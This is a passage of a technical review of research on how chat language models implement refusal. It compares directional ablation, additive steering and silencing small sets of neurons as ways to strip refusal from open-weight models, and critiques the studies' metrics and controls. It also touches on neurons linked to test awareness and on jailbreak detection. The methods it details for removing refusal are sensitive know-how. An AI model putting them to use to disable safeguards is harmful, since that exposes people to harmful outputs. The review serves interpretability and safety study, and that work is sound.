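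Directional ablation at every layer keeps the component at zero whatever the later layers compute, though their output in other directions can still change.

Researchers have studied the gap between direct and total effects mostly for next-token scores. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the ablated part's direct effect. If removing an attention head directly lowers the score by 2 points but the score falls by only 0.5, later layers have made up 1.5. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found the same kind of compensation after ablating whole attention layers. At one layer, compensation accounted for 92% of the variance in how the later direct effects changed. But at every layer past the thirteenth, compensation replaced only part of the loss on average.

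It might seem that the later layers detect the damage and switch on a backup. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a simpler explanation, based on four chat models judging whether statements are true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the right verdict. Ahmad and colleagues changed these neurons' activations in steps and measured how much each of 81 later units (neurons and similar single directions) contributed to the verdict. For 68 of them the contribution followed roughly a straight line,

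$$E(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}+\gamma\lambda,$$

where $\lambda=1$ is the normal run and $\lambda=-1$ gives the core neurons the activation they would have for the opposite statement. In 52 of the 68, the slope $\gamma$ was negative. Most of these units already worked against the core neurons in the normal run, and they opposed them less as the signal weakened. On this account nothing switches on after an ablation. Ahmad and colleagues selected the 81 units because their write vectors favour or suppress words about truth and falsehood, so the proportion of opposing units may not be typical. They also tested a single task with a one-word answer, and refusal may work differently.

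Zero isn't a neutral value when ablating a neuron. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 5 on harmful prompts and 3 on harmless ones. Setting it to its harmless average lowers it by 2, but setting it to zero lowers it by 5, to well below what a harmless prompt would normally produce. The size of the overshoot differs between neurons and between prompts.

### Which layers write the direction

In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) computed a version of this sum for real refusal directions in Gemma-2-2B-IT, Phi-4-Mini, Qwen3-4B and the 24-billion-parameter Mistral-Small-3.2. Their components were entire attention or MLP layers, each of which can contain thousands of neurons. In each model, they found the layer where removing the difference in means worked best, which left 27 to 39 components upstream, counting the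 token embedding as one.

They then removed the direction from each component's output separately, before the output joined the stream. They started with all upstream components in the edit and repeatedly dropped the one that mattered least. At first they judged a component by its effect on the average projection, and later by its effect on the share of harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer, as judged by the classifier Llama Guard 3. They stopped when dropping another component would have lowered that share by more than five percentage points on 463 validation prompts, and scored the final sets on 512 other prompts.

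| Model | Components in the final edit | Share of upstream components | Steering effect kept | Harmful answers when editing only the other components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 13 of 27 | 48.1% | 88.3% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4-Mini | 11 of 29 | 37.9% | 96.5% | 3.3% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 10 of 35 | 28.6% | 100.5% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 11 of 39 | 28.2% | 90.9% | 34.6% |

"Steering effect kept" compares each edit with removing the direction once, at the chosen point in the stream. That baseline is a little weak for Mistral, which gave harmful answers to 93.6% of prompts when all 35 upstream components were edited and to 85.9% when only the selected ten were. Compared with editing all 35, editing the ten keeps about 92% of the effect, rather than the 100.5% it keeps compared with the single removal.

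The last column shows the results when Siu and colleagues removed the direction from every upstream component except the selected ones. Refusal stayed almost intact in Gemma and Phi, so the selected components could sustain it by themselves. Qwen3-4B gave harmful answers to about a third of the prompts, which suggests that its unselected components also matter. Siu and colleagues interpret the Qwen and Mistral results as a sign of redundancy.

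Siu and colleagues found redundancy among the components in all four models. At the start of their search, leaving any single component out of the edit made almost no difference. Individual components became important only after the search had removed others that could do the same job. The final sets aren't unique, because at more than half of the steps at least two components were nearly tied for removal. When they broke the ties at random, 8 to 12 components per model remained in every run, and another 3 to 9 remained in only some runs. Success rates differed by no more than 2.8 points between runs.

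The sets are more sensitive to the stopping rules than Siu and colleagues suggest. They write that success stays within about five points of the main result at every setting they tried, but their figures show drops of 13 to 20 points in three of the four models when the first stage was allowed to discard more. The smaller sets, at 20% to 24% of components, still gave roughly three quarters of the effect of editing everything upstream. The effect seems to shrink gradually as more components are discarded, rather than depend on a sharp boundary between components that write refusal and components that don't.

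Limiting the edit greatly reduced the damage to other abilities in one model, Phi-4-Mini. Removing the direction from every upstream component lowered the model's score by 22.4 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by 28.1 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The smaller edit lowered the scores by 2.0 and 1.4 points. It also changed only about half of the stream's coordinates, so the choice of components may not fully explain the difference. Neither edit did much harm in the other three models.

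### Attention and MLP contributions

Siu and colleagues also directly measured how much each selected component contributes to the direction. If $r_c$ is the difference between component $c$'s mean output on harmful and on harmless prompts, its share is $r_c\cdot r/\|r\|^2$. The selected components' shares total only 50% to 63% of the direction, even though editing those components gives 88% to 101% of the effect on behaviour. So lowering the projection part of the way may be enough, as in the invented example when 5.5 already looks harmless. Later layers may also account for some of the difference, because the shares measure only direct effects.

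Attention layers make the largest individual contributions in all four models, although MLP layers outnumber them 32 to 13 among the selected components. The outputs of MLP layers mostly point towards refusal on both harmful and harmless prompts, so much of their contribution cancels when the two are subtracted. The outputs of several attention layers point towards refusal on harmful prompts but less so, or against it, on harmless ones. This makes sense because only attention can bring information about the request to the final token. The pattern also means that neurons may supply a good part of the refusal component while contributing little to telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

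A layer's direct contribution to the refusal direction can be a misleading guide to how editing that layer affects refusal. In Qwen3-4B, removing the direction from layer outputs was about ten points less successful at reducing refusal when the edit left out two MLP layers. Both layers write against the direction on average, so removing it from their output would be expected to strengthen refusal.

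Other evidence also suggests that attention is important. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) projected the output of single attention heads onto refusal directions and found that most projections were near zero, but a small group stood out. Late MLP layers also contributed, mainly to the part specific to refusing for lack of knowledge. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) ranked a model's weights by their importance for refusal. In an 8-billion-parameter model, a disproportionate number of the top-ranked weights came from the second quarter of the layers and from the attention layers' value matrices, which determine what information a head passes on. A 1-billion-parameter model showed little localisation of any kind, so the pattern may depend on model size.

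### Half of the coordinates

Siu and colleagues also claim that the refusal direction is sparse in the residual stream's own coordinates. They kept only the largest coordinates of $r$, enough to cover 95% of its squared length, which took 51% to 54% of the coordinates. Applied to the selected components, this reduced edit preserved 86% to 99% of the full steering effect. They conclude that refusal lines up with particular axes of the stream.

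The numbers don't really support this, because needing about half of the coordinates is close to what one would expect from a direction with no special relation to the axes. When a vector's coordinates are random draws from a bell curve, the largest 55% or so also account for 95% of its squared length, since squaring makes small values negligible. Siu and colleagues themselves describe the coordinates of $r$ as roughly bell-shaped, with between one and eight extreme values per model.

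They ran two controls. One used only the smallest coordinates, about half of the total, and had little effect. But those coordinates hold just 5% to 10% of the direction's squared length, so the edit could hardly have worked. The other control rotated $r$ at random, kept the same number of its largest coordinates and left the activations unrotated. Success fell to between 0.6% and 11.2% of the full effect. But a randomly rotated direction is a random direction, and removing one does little with or without a mask. Testing whether the axes matter would require rotating the activations together with the direction and then selecting coordinates in the rotated system. If about half of them still sufficed, the result would not depend on the original axes.

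### Circuits of 100 to 200 neurons

Herring and colleagues edited neurons rather than layers or coordinates. They give Arora and colleagues' work on singular and plural verbs as their reason.

Arora and colleagues used pairs of unfinished sentences that differ in the number of the subject, such as "The parents" and "The parent". They ranked neurons on 300 pairs for each of four sentence types, and tested the resulting sets on 40 new pairs. The behaviour $m$ was the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one. For a set of neurons $C$, they define faithfulness as

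$$F(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

$m(M)$ is the result for the intact model, $m(\varnothing)$ is the result with every neuron held at its average, and $m(C)$ is the result when only the neurons in $C$ vary freely. Completeness is the same fraction with the roles swapped: the neurons in $C$ are held at their averages and all the others vary. An ideal set has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, because the behaviour remains when only the neurons in the set vary and disappears when they are held at their averages. A set of about 200 neurons came close to both values. This test is more demanding than silencing a set and observing that a behaviour weakens.

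Their better method of ranking scores a neuron by

$$\Delta a_j\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_j},$$

the change in its activation between the two sentences times the sensitivity of the result to that activation. (They calculate the sensitivity on a copy of the model with its nonlinear steps replaced by linear ones.) This has the same form as $\delta_j(\hat r^{\top}w_j)$, a neuron's contribution to the refusal direction. The overlap $\hat r^{\top}w_j$ covers only the direct path from the neuron to the stream, whereas the sensitivity also covers paths through later layers.

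A single neuron can have a large effect on a narrow task. Arora and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, they traced 257 influential neurons, picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six groups with labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. On most of the 50 questions, scaling just one neuron from the "say a capital" group made the model name the state instead of its capital.

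Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each token position, so their figure of 200 may include fewer than 200 different neurons. Those neurons are also sufficient only while the attention layers keep running. Arora and colleagues didn't test refusal, so their result doesn't show how many neurons refusal needs.

### A third of the components and 0.1% of the neurons

The selected sets contain 28% to 48% of the components, so they are sparse only in the weak sense that more than half of the components are dispensable. In Gemma-2-2B-IT and Phi-4-Mini, the sets include more than 60% of the upstream MLP layers.

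The finding by Siu and colleagues doesn't contradict claims about 0.1% of neurons, because their percentage counts whole components rather than individual neurons. An MLP layer in Llama-2-7b has about 11,000 neurons, so nine such layers would have about 99,000, or 28% of the model's total. About 350 neurons make up 0.1% of the total, but if they were spread over all the layers, they would be in 100% of the MLP components. A few neurons in each selected layer might account for most of its contribution to the refusal direction, but Siu and colleagues didn't look inside the layers.

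Siu and colleagues remove only the part of a component's output that lies along the refusal direction, while Herring and colleagues silence their neurons completely. Siu and colleagues look for a set of components that keeps nearly all of the steering effect. Herring and colleagues' main result is that refusals fall by more than half.

Herring and colleagues describe their small group of neurons as the components of the refusal direction. To show this, they would have to sum $\delta_j(\hat r^{\top}w_j)$ over the chosen neurons and find that the total is close to the length of $r$. They chose neurons by the size of $\delta_j$ alone and did not use the overlap $\hat r^{\top}w_j$. Their experiments are evidence that the neurons affect refusal, but not that they write the direction.

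The neurons' position makes it less likely that they write the refusal direction. In Herring and colleagues' layer-by-layer counts for two chat models, the last quarter of the layers contains 90% of the 200 neurons with the largest differences for refusal in Llama-3.2-1B, and 95% in Qwen2.5-3B. Neurons selected the same way for naming capitals and for verb agreement are about as concentrated there, so the late position isn't special to refusal. It may partly reflect the selection rule, since ranking neurons by raw difference favours layers with large activations. If the refusal direction is already present well before those layers, as it was in the four models that Siu and colleagues studied, most of these neurons come too late to have written it. They may instead respond to it and help turn it into a reply.

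## Silencing a small set of neurons compared with steering

Neuron ablation and steering change the same sum in different ways, and only an experiment can show which one changes refusal with less damage to the rest of the model. Herring and colleagues at Nous Research, a company that develops open-weight models, published the main direct comparison in May 2026. They tested eight chat models from the Llama and Qwen families and the base model behind each one. They conclude that silencing neurons reduces refusal without the damage to text that steering causes. Their results support the claim about refusal for most of the models, but the claim about text damage holds only against additive steering at high strength. Other experiments suggest that directional ablation would have been much harder to outperform.

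### Choosing the neurons

Herring and colleagues call their method contrastive neuron attribution. They run harmful and harmless prompts through the model and record every MLP neuron's activation at the last token before the reply. Each neuron's score, $\delta_j$, is the difference between its average activations on the two sets. They rank the neurons from all layers together by $|\delta_j|$ and keep the top 0.1%. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, according to *Model Neuroscience*, a Nous Research blog post about the same work, so the method keeps about 459 of 458,752 neurons.

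Herring and colleagues silence these neurons by multiplying their activations by zero whenever the model runs. Multiplying by a number between 0 and 1 partly suppresses them, and multiplying by 2 amplifies them.

The search takes little compute because it needs only one pass through the model per prompt and no gradients or extra networks. The main test of refusal used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts to choose the neurons, while the comparison with steering used only eight of each. The eight harmless prompts are worded like the harmful ones, so a neuron that responds only to the form of a question should get a low score.

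Herring and colleagues also exclude neurons that are highly active on most prompts, meaning those in the top 0.1% of activations on at least 80% of a varied set. These neurons probably help to produce text of any kind, so excluding them may be one reason the intervention does so little harm to fluency.

Ranking neurons by the raw difference in average activation can favour neurons that barely separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Suppose neuron A averages 20 on harmful prompts and 17 on harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 15, while neuron B averages 1.0 and 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.2. B separates the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly and A barely does, yet A ranks higher because its difference is 3 and B's is 0.8. Feng and colleagues avoid this in their search for a different kind of neuron by dividing the difference by the standard deviation, which would give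 A a score of 0.2 and B a score of 4. However, silencing a neuron with large activations also changes the residual stream more, so ranking by the raw difference favours neurons that can have a large effect.

Herring and colleagues chose 0.1% because it worked reliably at every model size. They did not look for the smallest set that works, so the figure doesn't measure how many neurons refusal depends on. Also in May 2026, researchers at Apple found that a single neuron was enough to match directional ablation in seven open models.

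### Refusal rates before and after

The main test used the 100 harmful prompts of JailbreakBench, a public benchmark.

| Chat model | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 90% | 34% | 62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84% | 47% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 34% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86% | 18% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93% | 12% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90% | 58% | 36% |
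| Qwen2.5-7B | 87% | 2% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78% | 8% | 90% |

The average refusal rate fell from 87% to 27%. Herring and colleagues summarise this as a fall of more than 50% across all the architectures they tested. That is true of the average for each family, but not of the two models with 3 billion parameters. With 100 prompts, the standard error of a rate near 50% is about five points, so Llama-3.2-3B's 47% is compatible with a true rate of 42%, exactly half its original rate. Qwen2.5-3B's 58% is 13 points above half its original rate, which is hard to attribute to chance.

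The intervention worked very well on the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, so model size doesn't explain the weak results. The 0.1% threshold may be too low for some models. Herring and colleagues report no refusal rates for other thresholds, so it is unclear whether silencing more neurons would have closed the gap.

Directional ablation seems to remove refusal more completely than silencing neurons. When Arditi and colleagues ablated the refusal direction in Llama-3 8B, the refusal rate fell from 95% to 1%. Llama-3.1-8B, a later version of that model, still refused 34% of the prompts after neurons were silenced. Both tests used JailbreakBench and counted refusals by phrase matching, but the comparison is rough because the models and other details of the tests differ.

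### Two baselines for the same models

To compare silencing neurons with steering, Herring and colleagues ran the models again with neurons chosen from the eight pairs of prompts. The next table gives refusal rates before any intervention and with each method at full strength. The text score runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means less repetition in a reply.

| Chat model | No intervention | Neurons silenced | Text score | Additive steering | Text score |
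|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.4% | 20.2% | 0.975 | 0.0% | 0.554 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.6% | 26.3% | 0.977 | 0.0% | 0.431 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.9% | 5.1% | 0.969 | 38.4% | 0.493 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.7% | 12.1% | 0.981 | 0.0% | 0.569 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 97.0% | 26.3% | 0.982 | 100% | 0.888 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 92.9% | 34.3% | 0.984 | 0.0% | 0.844 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.8% | 13.1% | 0.980 | 5.1% | 0.414 |
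| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.7% | 5.1% | 0.983 | 98.0% | 0.406 |

The unmodified Llama-3.2-1B refuses 43.4% of harmful prompts here, but 90% in the main test. The unmodified refusal rate also differs between the two tests by 26 points for Llama-3.2-3B, by 12 or 13 for Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, and by at most five for the other four models. Herring and colleagues attribute the differences to the smaller set of prompts they used to find the neurons. That can't be the reason, because the choice of neurons doesn't affect an unmodified model.

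Something else must have changed, such as the test prompts, the conversation formatting, how tokens were picked or the list of stock phrases. The percentages in the second table all correspond to whole numbers out of 99, so one prompt may have dropped out, but that can't explain a 47-point gap. Formatting is a plausible cause. Arditi and colleagues found that some models are very sensitive to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's message. After the refusal direction was removed, Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 22.6% of test prompts with its default system prompt and 79.9% without it. The figures for Qwen 7B were 79.2% and 74.8%. A similar difference in set-up would fit the pattern here, because three of the four models whose baselines moved most are Llama models.

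The two tests also give different results for how well the method works. In the second test, refusals fell by more than half in all eight models, including the two where they did not in the main test. Llama-3.1-8B still refused 34% of prompts when the silenced neurons were chosen from 100 pairs, but only 5.1% when they were chosen from eight, although more data should normally give a better choice of neurons. Either the set-up affects the outcome about as much as the choice of neurons does, or the result is sensitive to the particular prompts used in the search. This discrepancy has less effect on the comparison between silencing neurons and steering, because both methods started from the same baseline.

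### What the text score measures

Silencing neurons kept the text score above 0.96 in every chat model, while additive steering at full strength lowered it to below 0.60 in six of the eight. The score is $1-r$, where $r$ is the share of word sequences that repeat earlier ones. For example, two of the six pairs of neighbouring words in "the dog ran and the dog ran" are repeats, so the score is 0.67.

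The score therefore detects one kind of failure, in which a model gets stuck in a loop. It doesn't fall when an answer is false, off topic or useless, as long as the wording varies. Herring and colleagues describe the replies after neuron ablation as coherent and useful, but the score is evidence only that the models don't loop.

Loops also distort the refusal rates. Herring and colleagues explain that phrase matching sometimes counted broken text as refusal, which is why Qwen2.5-1.5B appears to refuse 100% of prompts under additive steering and Qwen2.5-72B appears to refuse 98%. The opposite error is just as likely. In the three Llama models with a refusal rate of 0%, the text scores are between 0.43 and 0.57, so many of the replies counted as non-refusals were probably not answers either.

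Herring and colleagues also gave the models 1,000 questions from MMLU. Average accuracy across the eight chat models stayed within one point of the baseline at every strength of neuron ablation, which is good evidence that the models kept their general knowledge. Additive steering at full strength lowered accuracy to almost zero. MMLU questions have four options, so a model choosing at random would get about 25% right. A score near zero suggests that the steered models had stopped giving answers in a usable form, so it mostly confirms that their text had broken down.

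A separate test assessed what the models supplied once they stopped refusing. Llama-3.3-70B scored the responses with the rubric from StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark, from 0 for refusal to 1 for compliance. After neuron ablation, scores rose by an average of 6% for the Llama models and 31% for the Qwen models. In the main test, refusal rates had fallen by an average of 54 points for the Llama models and 67 for the Qwen models. Herring and colleagues don't specify whether the 6% and 31% are relative changes or percentage points, but either way, the Llama models' harmful compliance rose much less than the fall in refusals would suggest.

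### The two scales of strength

Herring and colleagues plot both methods against a strength $\alpha$ that runs from 0 to 1, but $\alpha=1$ means something different for each. In neuron ablation, $\alpha=1$ is a natural end point because the neurons then contribute nothing. In additive steering, the size of the intervention at $\alpha=1$ is the length of the steering vector $v$, which the experimenter chooses. Doubling that length doubles the intervention at every value of $\alpha$.

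Suppose the silenced neurons together write a vector of length 5 to the residual stream, and $v$ has length 50. Steering at $\alpha=1$ then moves the stream ten times as far as silencing the neurons does, and steering at $\alpha=0.1$ moves it equally far. I invented these numbers because Herring and colleagues give neither length. They also don't state at which layer they added $v$ or how they scaled it.

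Other experiments show that steering at a strength of 1 can do almost no damage but also have almost no effect on free text. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* introduced the version of additive steering that Herring and colleagues compare with their own method. Its experiments added or subtracted a refusal vector at a single layer. Subtracting the vector from Llama 2 13B Chat at a strength of 1 changed the average probability of the correct answer on two-option MMLU questions from 0.63 to 0.64. At the same strength, GPT-4 rated how much Llama 2 7B Chat refused in free text on a scale of 1 to 10, and the average was 4.62 without steering, 4.62 after adding the vector and 4.60 after subtracting it. Text quality deteriorated at larger strengths, so the researchers limited the range of strengths they used.

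Arditi and colleagues got a third result by subtracting the difference in means once, at the layer it came from. In Llama-3 8B this lowered the refusal rate from 95% to 1%, the same as directional ablation, and the text did not collapse. So a nominal strength of 1 had no visible effect on refusal in one study, removed refusal with moderate side effects in another, and made most of the models repeat themselves in the study by Herring and colleagues. The studies used different models and vectors, but their results show that additive steering has no standard full strength.

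A fairer test would compare text quality with both methods set to reach the same refusal rate. The gap would probably be much smaller, because Herring and colleagues report that additive steering reduced refusals by a comparable amount at moderate strengths, and that text quality fell sharply only beyond $\alpha=0.5$.

Neuron ablation still has one practical advantage, which is that it doesn't require a search for a safe strength. Its strongest setting is zero activation, and text quality remained good at that setting in all eight chat models. With additive steering, a strength that suits one model may ruin the text of another.

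### Directional ablation as the stronger rival

Herring and colleagues present neuron ablation as avoiding the quality trade-offs of residual-stream methods in general, but the only such method they tested was additive steering. Directional ablation is also a residual-stream method and, like neuron ablation, has no strength to tune.

Arditi and colleagues compared directional ablation with subtracting the direction in 13 chat models. The two methods reduced refusals about equally. To measure side effects, they had each unmodified model answer 100 harmless instructions, then computed the edited model's cross-entropy loss on those answers. This loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the edited model gives to each token in the answer. Directional ablation raised the loss by 0.003 to 0.068, and subtraction raised it by 0.10 to 0.60.

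In Llama-3 8B, directional ablation raised the cross-entropy loss by 0.018, which makes the typical token about 2% less probable, while subtraction raised it by 0.246, or about 22% less probable. Subtraction does worse because it overshoots on harmless prompts. On MMLU, directional ablation changed the scores of 11 of the 13 models by less than one point. The largest drop was 2.0 points, in Qwen 7B.

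These MMLU results are about the same as those Herring and colleagues report for neuron ablation. This makes sense because both methods remove something the model itself computes, so they remove less when the model computes less of it. Neuron ablation may still hurt performance somewhat, because Herring and colleagues' ranking also picks some neurons that are more active on harmless prompts than on harmful ones.

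Arditi and colleagues also screened their directions for side effects on harmless prompts. Herring and colleagues filter out neurons that are active on everything, which serves a similar purpose, but they describe no comparable check on the additive vector. Part of the difference they measured could therefore come from applying one method more carefully than the other.

In the available results, directional ablation removes more refusals than neuron ablation, and neither method harms general knowledge much. A direct comparison would need to use the same models, prompts and system prompt for both methods, with a judge model scoring the replies.

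### Base models

Herring and colleagues repeated the experiment on the eight base models to see whether the neurons matter only after safety training. They found neurons in the base models with similar differences in activation, but report that ablating them did not change refusal.

| Base model | No intervention | Neurons silenced |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0% | 8.1% |
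| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12.1% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.1% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.2% | 16.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 35.4% | 21.2% |

Four of these models refuse about 5% of prompts or fewer, so no intervention could lower their rates by much, and we can learn little from them about what the neurons do. Qwen2.5-72B, the base model with the highest refusal rate, also had the largest drop in percentage points, from 35.4% to 21.2%. This is a relative fall of 40%, more than the 36% that Herring and colleagues count as a successful reduction in the chat version of Qwen2.5-3B. Llama-3.1-70B's refusal rate fell from 12.1% to 3.0%.

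With 99 or 100 prompts, each of these two drops is a little more than two standard errors. Among eight models, one or two results of that size are suggestive but not conclusive. Nous Research's blog post more cautiously describes "little behavioral change" in base models. A safer conclusion is that the effect is much smaller in base models than in chat models, partly because base models seldom refuse anyway.

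The text scores are also less favourable here. In the base version of Llama-3.2-1B, the score at full strength was 0.658 with neurons silenced and 0.697 with additive steering. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.729 with both. Base models often repeat themselves without any intervention, so these scores may not reflect damage. But models with silenced neurons can still produce repetitive text.

### The missing random control

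Herring and colleagues report no matched random control in the main text or appendices. The base models can't substitute for one, because they don't show whether the choice of neurons to silence in the chat model matters.

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the effects of silencing selected and random units on how strongly a model's final layer represents harm. In every test on dense models, which use all their weights for every token, silencing the selected neurons had a larger effect than silencing matched random neurons. With attention heads, however, silencing random heads had the larger effect in 6 of 28 tests. Without this control, the researchers could have mistaken the selected heads in those tests for important parts of the mechanism.

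Fixing the activations of random neurons can also have an effect if there are enough of them. Feng and colleagues held 30,000 of the neurons that they linked to test awareness in QwQ-32B at fixed average activations. This lowered an internal measure of test awareness by 1.98 on prompts where the model had not yet written anything. Doing the same to 30,000 random neurons with the same distribution over layers lowered it by 1.07, more than half as much.

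Ideally, the control for Herring and colleagues' method would silence random neurons that match the selected ones in activation size as well as layer. Their ranking favours neurons with large activations, so random quiet neurons would be too easy a comparison. The selected neurons in this study would probably still have beaten such a control. Selected neurons clearly beat random ones in several other studies, and random damage seems very unlikely to cut Qwen2.5-7B's refusals from 87% to 2% while leaving its MMLU score and fluency intact. The control matters more for the weaker results, such as the drop from 90% to 58% in Qwen2.5-3B.

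Herring and colleagues write that intervening on only about the last 10% of layers is enough to steer behaviour. They did not test this, because their intervention silences the top 0.1% of neurons in whichever layers they occur. In Qwen2.5-3B, only 58% of the 200 highest-scoring neurons are in the last three of 36 layers. The share in Llama-3.2-1B is 87%, but that model has just 16 layers, so the last three make up 19% of the total. In Nous Research's plot for Llama-3.1-8B, the top 200 neurons are spread across 15 layers, the earliest about a third of the way through the model. Supporting the claim would require showing that silencing only the late neurons reduces refusals just as much.

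### Side effects and limits

An MMLU score and a measure of repetition can miss changes in other behaviour. For example, Feng and colleagues held 5,000 neurons linked to test awareness at fixed values. This almost stopped QwQ-32B from writing that it was being tested and left its accuracy on general-ability benchmarks unchanged, but it also unintentionally made the model refuse less. Silencing neurons chosen for refusal could likewise change other behaviour, and Herring and colleagues did not look for effects on honesty, tone or other safety behaviour.

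Editing neurons has also worked reliably only for reducing refusal so far. Nous Research notes that amplifying the chosen neurons still degrades the text, and that nobody yet knows why amplification does this when ablation doesn't. In the published replies to one prompt, doubling the activations made Llama-3.2-1B refuse more firmly but made Qwen2.5-3B repeat itself. Adding the refusal direction, by contrast, reliably makes models refuse more.

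All eight chat models are dense. Nous Research lists mixture-of-experts models among the cases it has not covered. Each layer of these models contains several MLPs and uses only some of them for each token. Many newer open-weight models have this design, and averaging a neuron's activation is less straightforward when its MLP is used for only some tokens.

### What the two kinds of intervention reveal

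Researchers also learn different things from steering and from ablating neurons. Ablation identifies individual neurons, which researchers can then examine one at a time or look for in another version of the model. A steering vector identifies a pattern shared by many neurons, but doesn't show which of them produce it and which respond to it.

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) traces the effects of refusal vectors through the model and finds that vectors from different methods work through similar pathways. About 10% of the model's edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another, were enough to reproduce the effect of steering on replies of several tokens. Like the sets of components that Siu and colleagues found, this is a much coarser kind of sparsity than 0.1% of the neurons.

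| | Silencing selected neurons | Steering along a direction |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on refusal | Average refusal rate fell from 87% to 27% in eight chat models, with relative falls of 36% to 98%. Amplification is unreliable. | Ablating the direction removed nearly all refusals in Llama-3 8B. Adding it makes models refuse harmless requests too. |
| Side effects | Little repetition and MMLU within one point on average. Effects on most other behaviour are unknown. | Additive steering can ruin the text at high strength. Directional ablation usually changes MMLU by less than one point but lowers TruthfulQA scores. |
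| Data needed | 8 to 100 prompts of each kind | For directional ablation, 128 prompts of each kind to compute the candidate directions and 32 to choose among them. Additive steering often uses hundreds of pairs. |
| What it reveals | Individual neurons whose removal lowers refusal, though without a random control in the main study | A direction that controls refusal, but not which units write it or read it |

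## Whether the neurons control refusal or only its wording

Herring and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". A model that stops using such phrases may have started to help, or it may still be refusing in different words. To tell which, we need to separate three things: recognising that a request is harmful, deciding not to help, and using a stock phrase to decline. Editing neurons could change the third without changing the first two.

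An intervention could affect any of the three, and each change would lower a refusal rate measured by matching phrases. A change that affects only the wording does not make the model comply with harmful requests.

### Recognising harm and refusing

Chat software wraps each request in a template whose last tokens mark the start of the model's turn. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the residual stream at the last token of the request and at the last token of the template. They chose these positions because a model may stop refusing a request when the template tokens are missing.

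At each position, the researchers averaged the residual stream separately over harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which average was closer to the exceptions, which were harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused. At the end of the request, the exceptions grouped by content, so the harmful requests that the model answered were closer to the harmful average. At the end of the template, the exceptions grouped by behaviour, so those same requests were closer to the harmless average.

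*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* acknowledges another possible explanation for the grouping: the model may misjudge the exceptions by the time it reaches the end of the template. Zhao and colleagues therefore also steered the models, with a harmfulness direction taken from the end of the request and a refusal direction taken from the end of the template. They report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two in Llama 2. Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates don't distinguish the two.

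To separate the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, Zhao and colleagues described a request to the model and asked whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. The usual answer for harmless requests was "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed it to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it unchanged.

This is good evidence that the refusal direction doesn't represent harmfulness, but the direction may represent only a tendency to produce certain words. "No" is a typical refusal word, so a direction that favours such words would give the same result. Zhao confirmed in an online reply to a reader that the "refusal rate" in this test is the share of "No" answers. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes a similar test in which the model could also decline to answer. Asked to classify a request, the model produced "I cannot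 assist" when steered away from compliance and "it is safe" when steered away from perceived harm.

The separation is less clear in some models. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, repeated the question about harm on newer models. Adding a harm direction reversed 33% of the answers in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In a second test on Llama, with the strength matched to a random direction, it reversed none.

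Reblitz-Richardson also ablated the refusal direction and tested whether models could still judge scenarios as right or wrong. In OLMo-3-7B, refusals fell from 25% to zero, but accuracy hardly changed. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while ablating random directions left it at about 75%. The Llama result suggests that removing refusal can also affect how a model assesses a request, although moral judgment is broader than recognising a harmful request.

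A model can also recognize a harmful request without refusing it when no steering is applied. Zhao and colleagues found that for some jailbreak prompts, the refusal signal was weak but the harmfulness signal remained strong. They used the harmfulness signal to build a detector, Latent Guard, which identified 75% of jailbreaks that used persuasion in Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. However, *harmfulness directions in olmo* warns that harmfulness directions may respond to superficial wording.

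Neurons probably play a limited part in recognizing harmful requests. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) argues that an MLP neuron can't compare tokens, so it can only transform safety signals already in the residual stream. A neuron near the end of the model could still affect either the decision to refuse or the wording of the refusal.

### Finding neurons that favour refusal words

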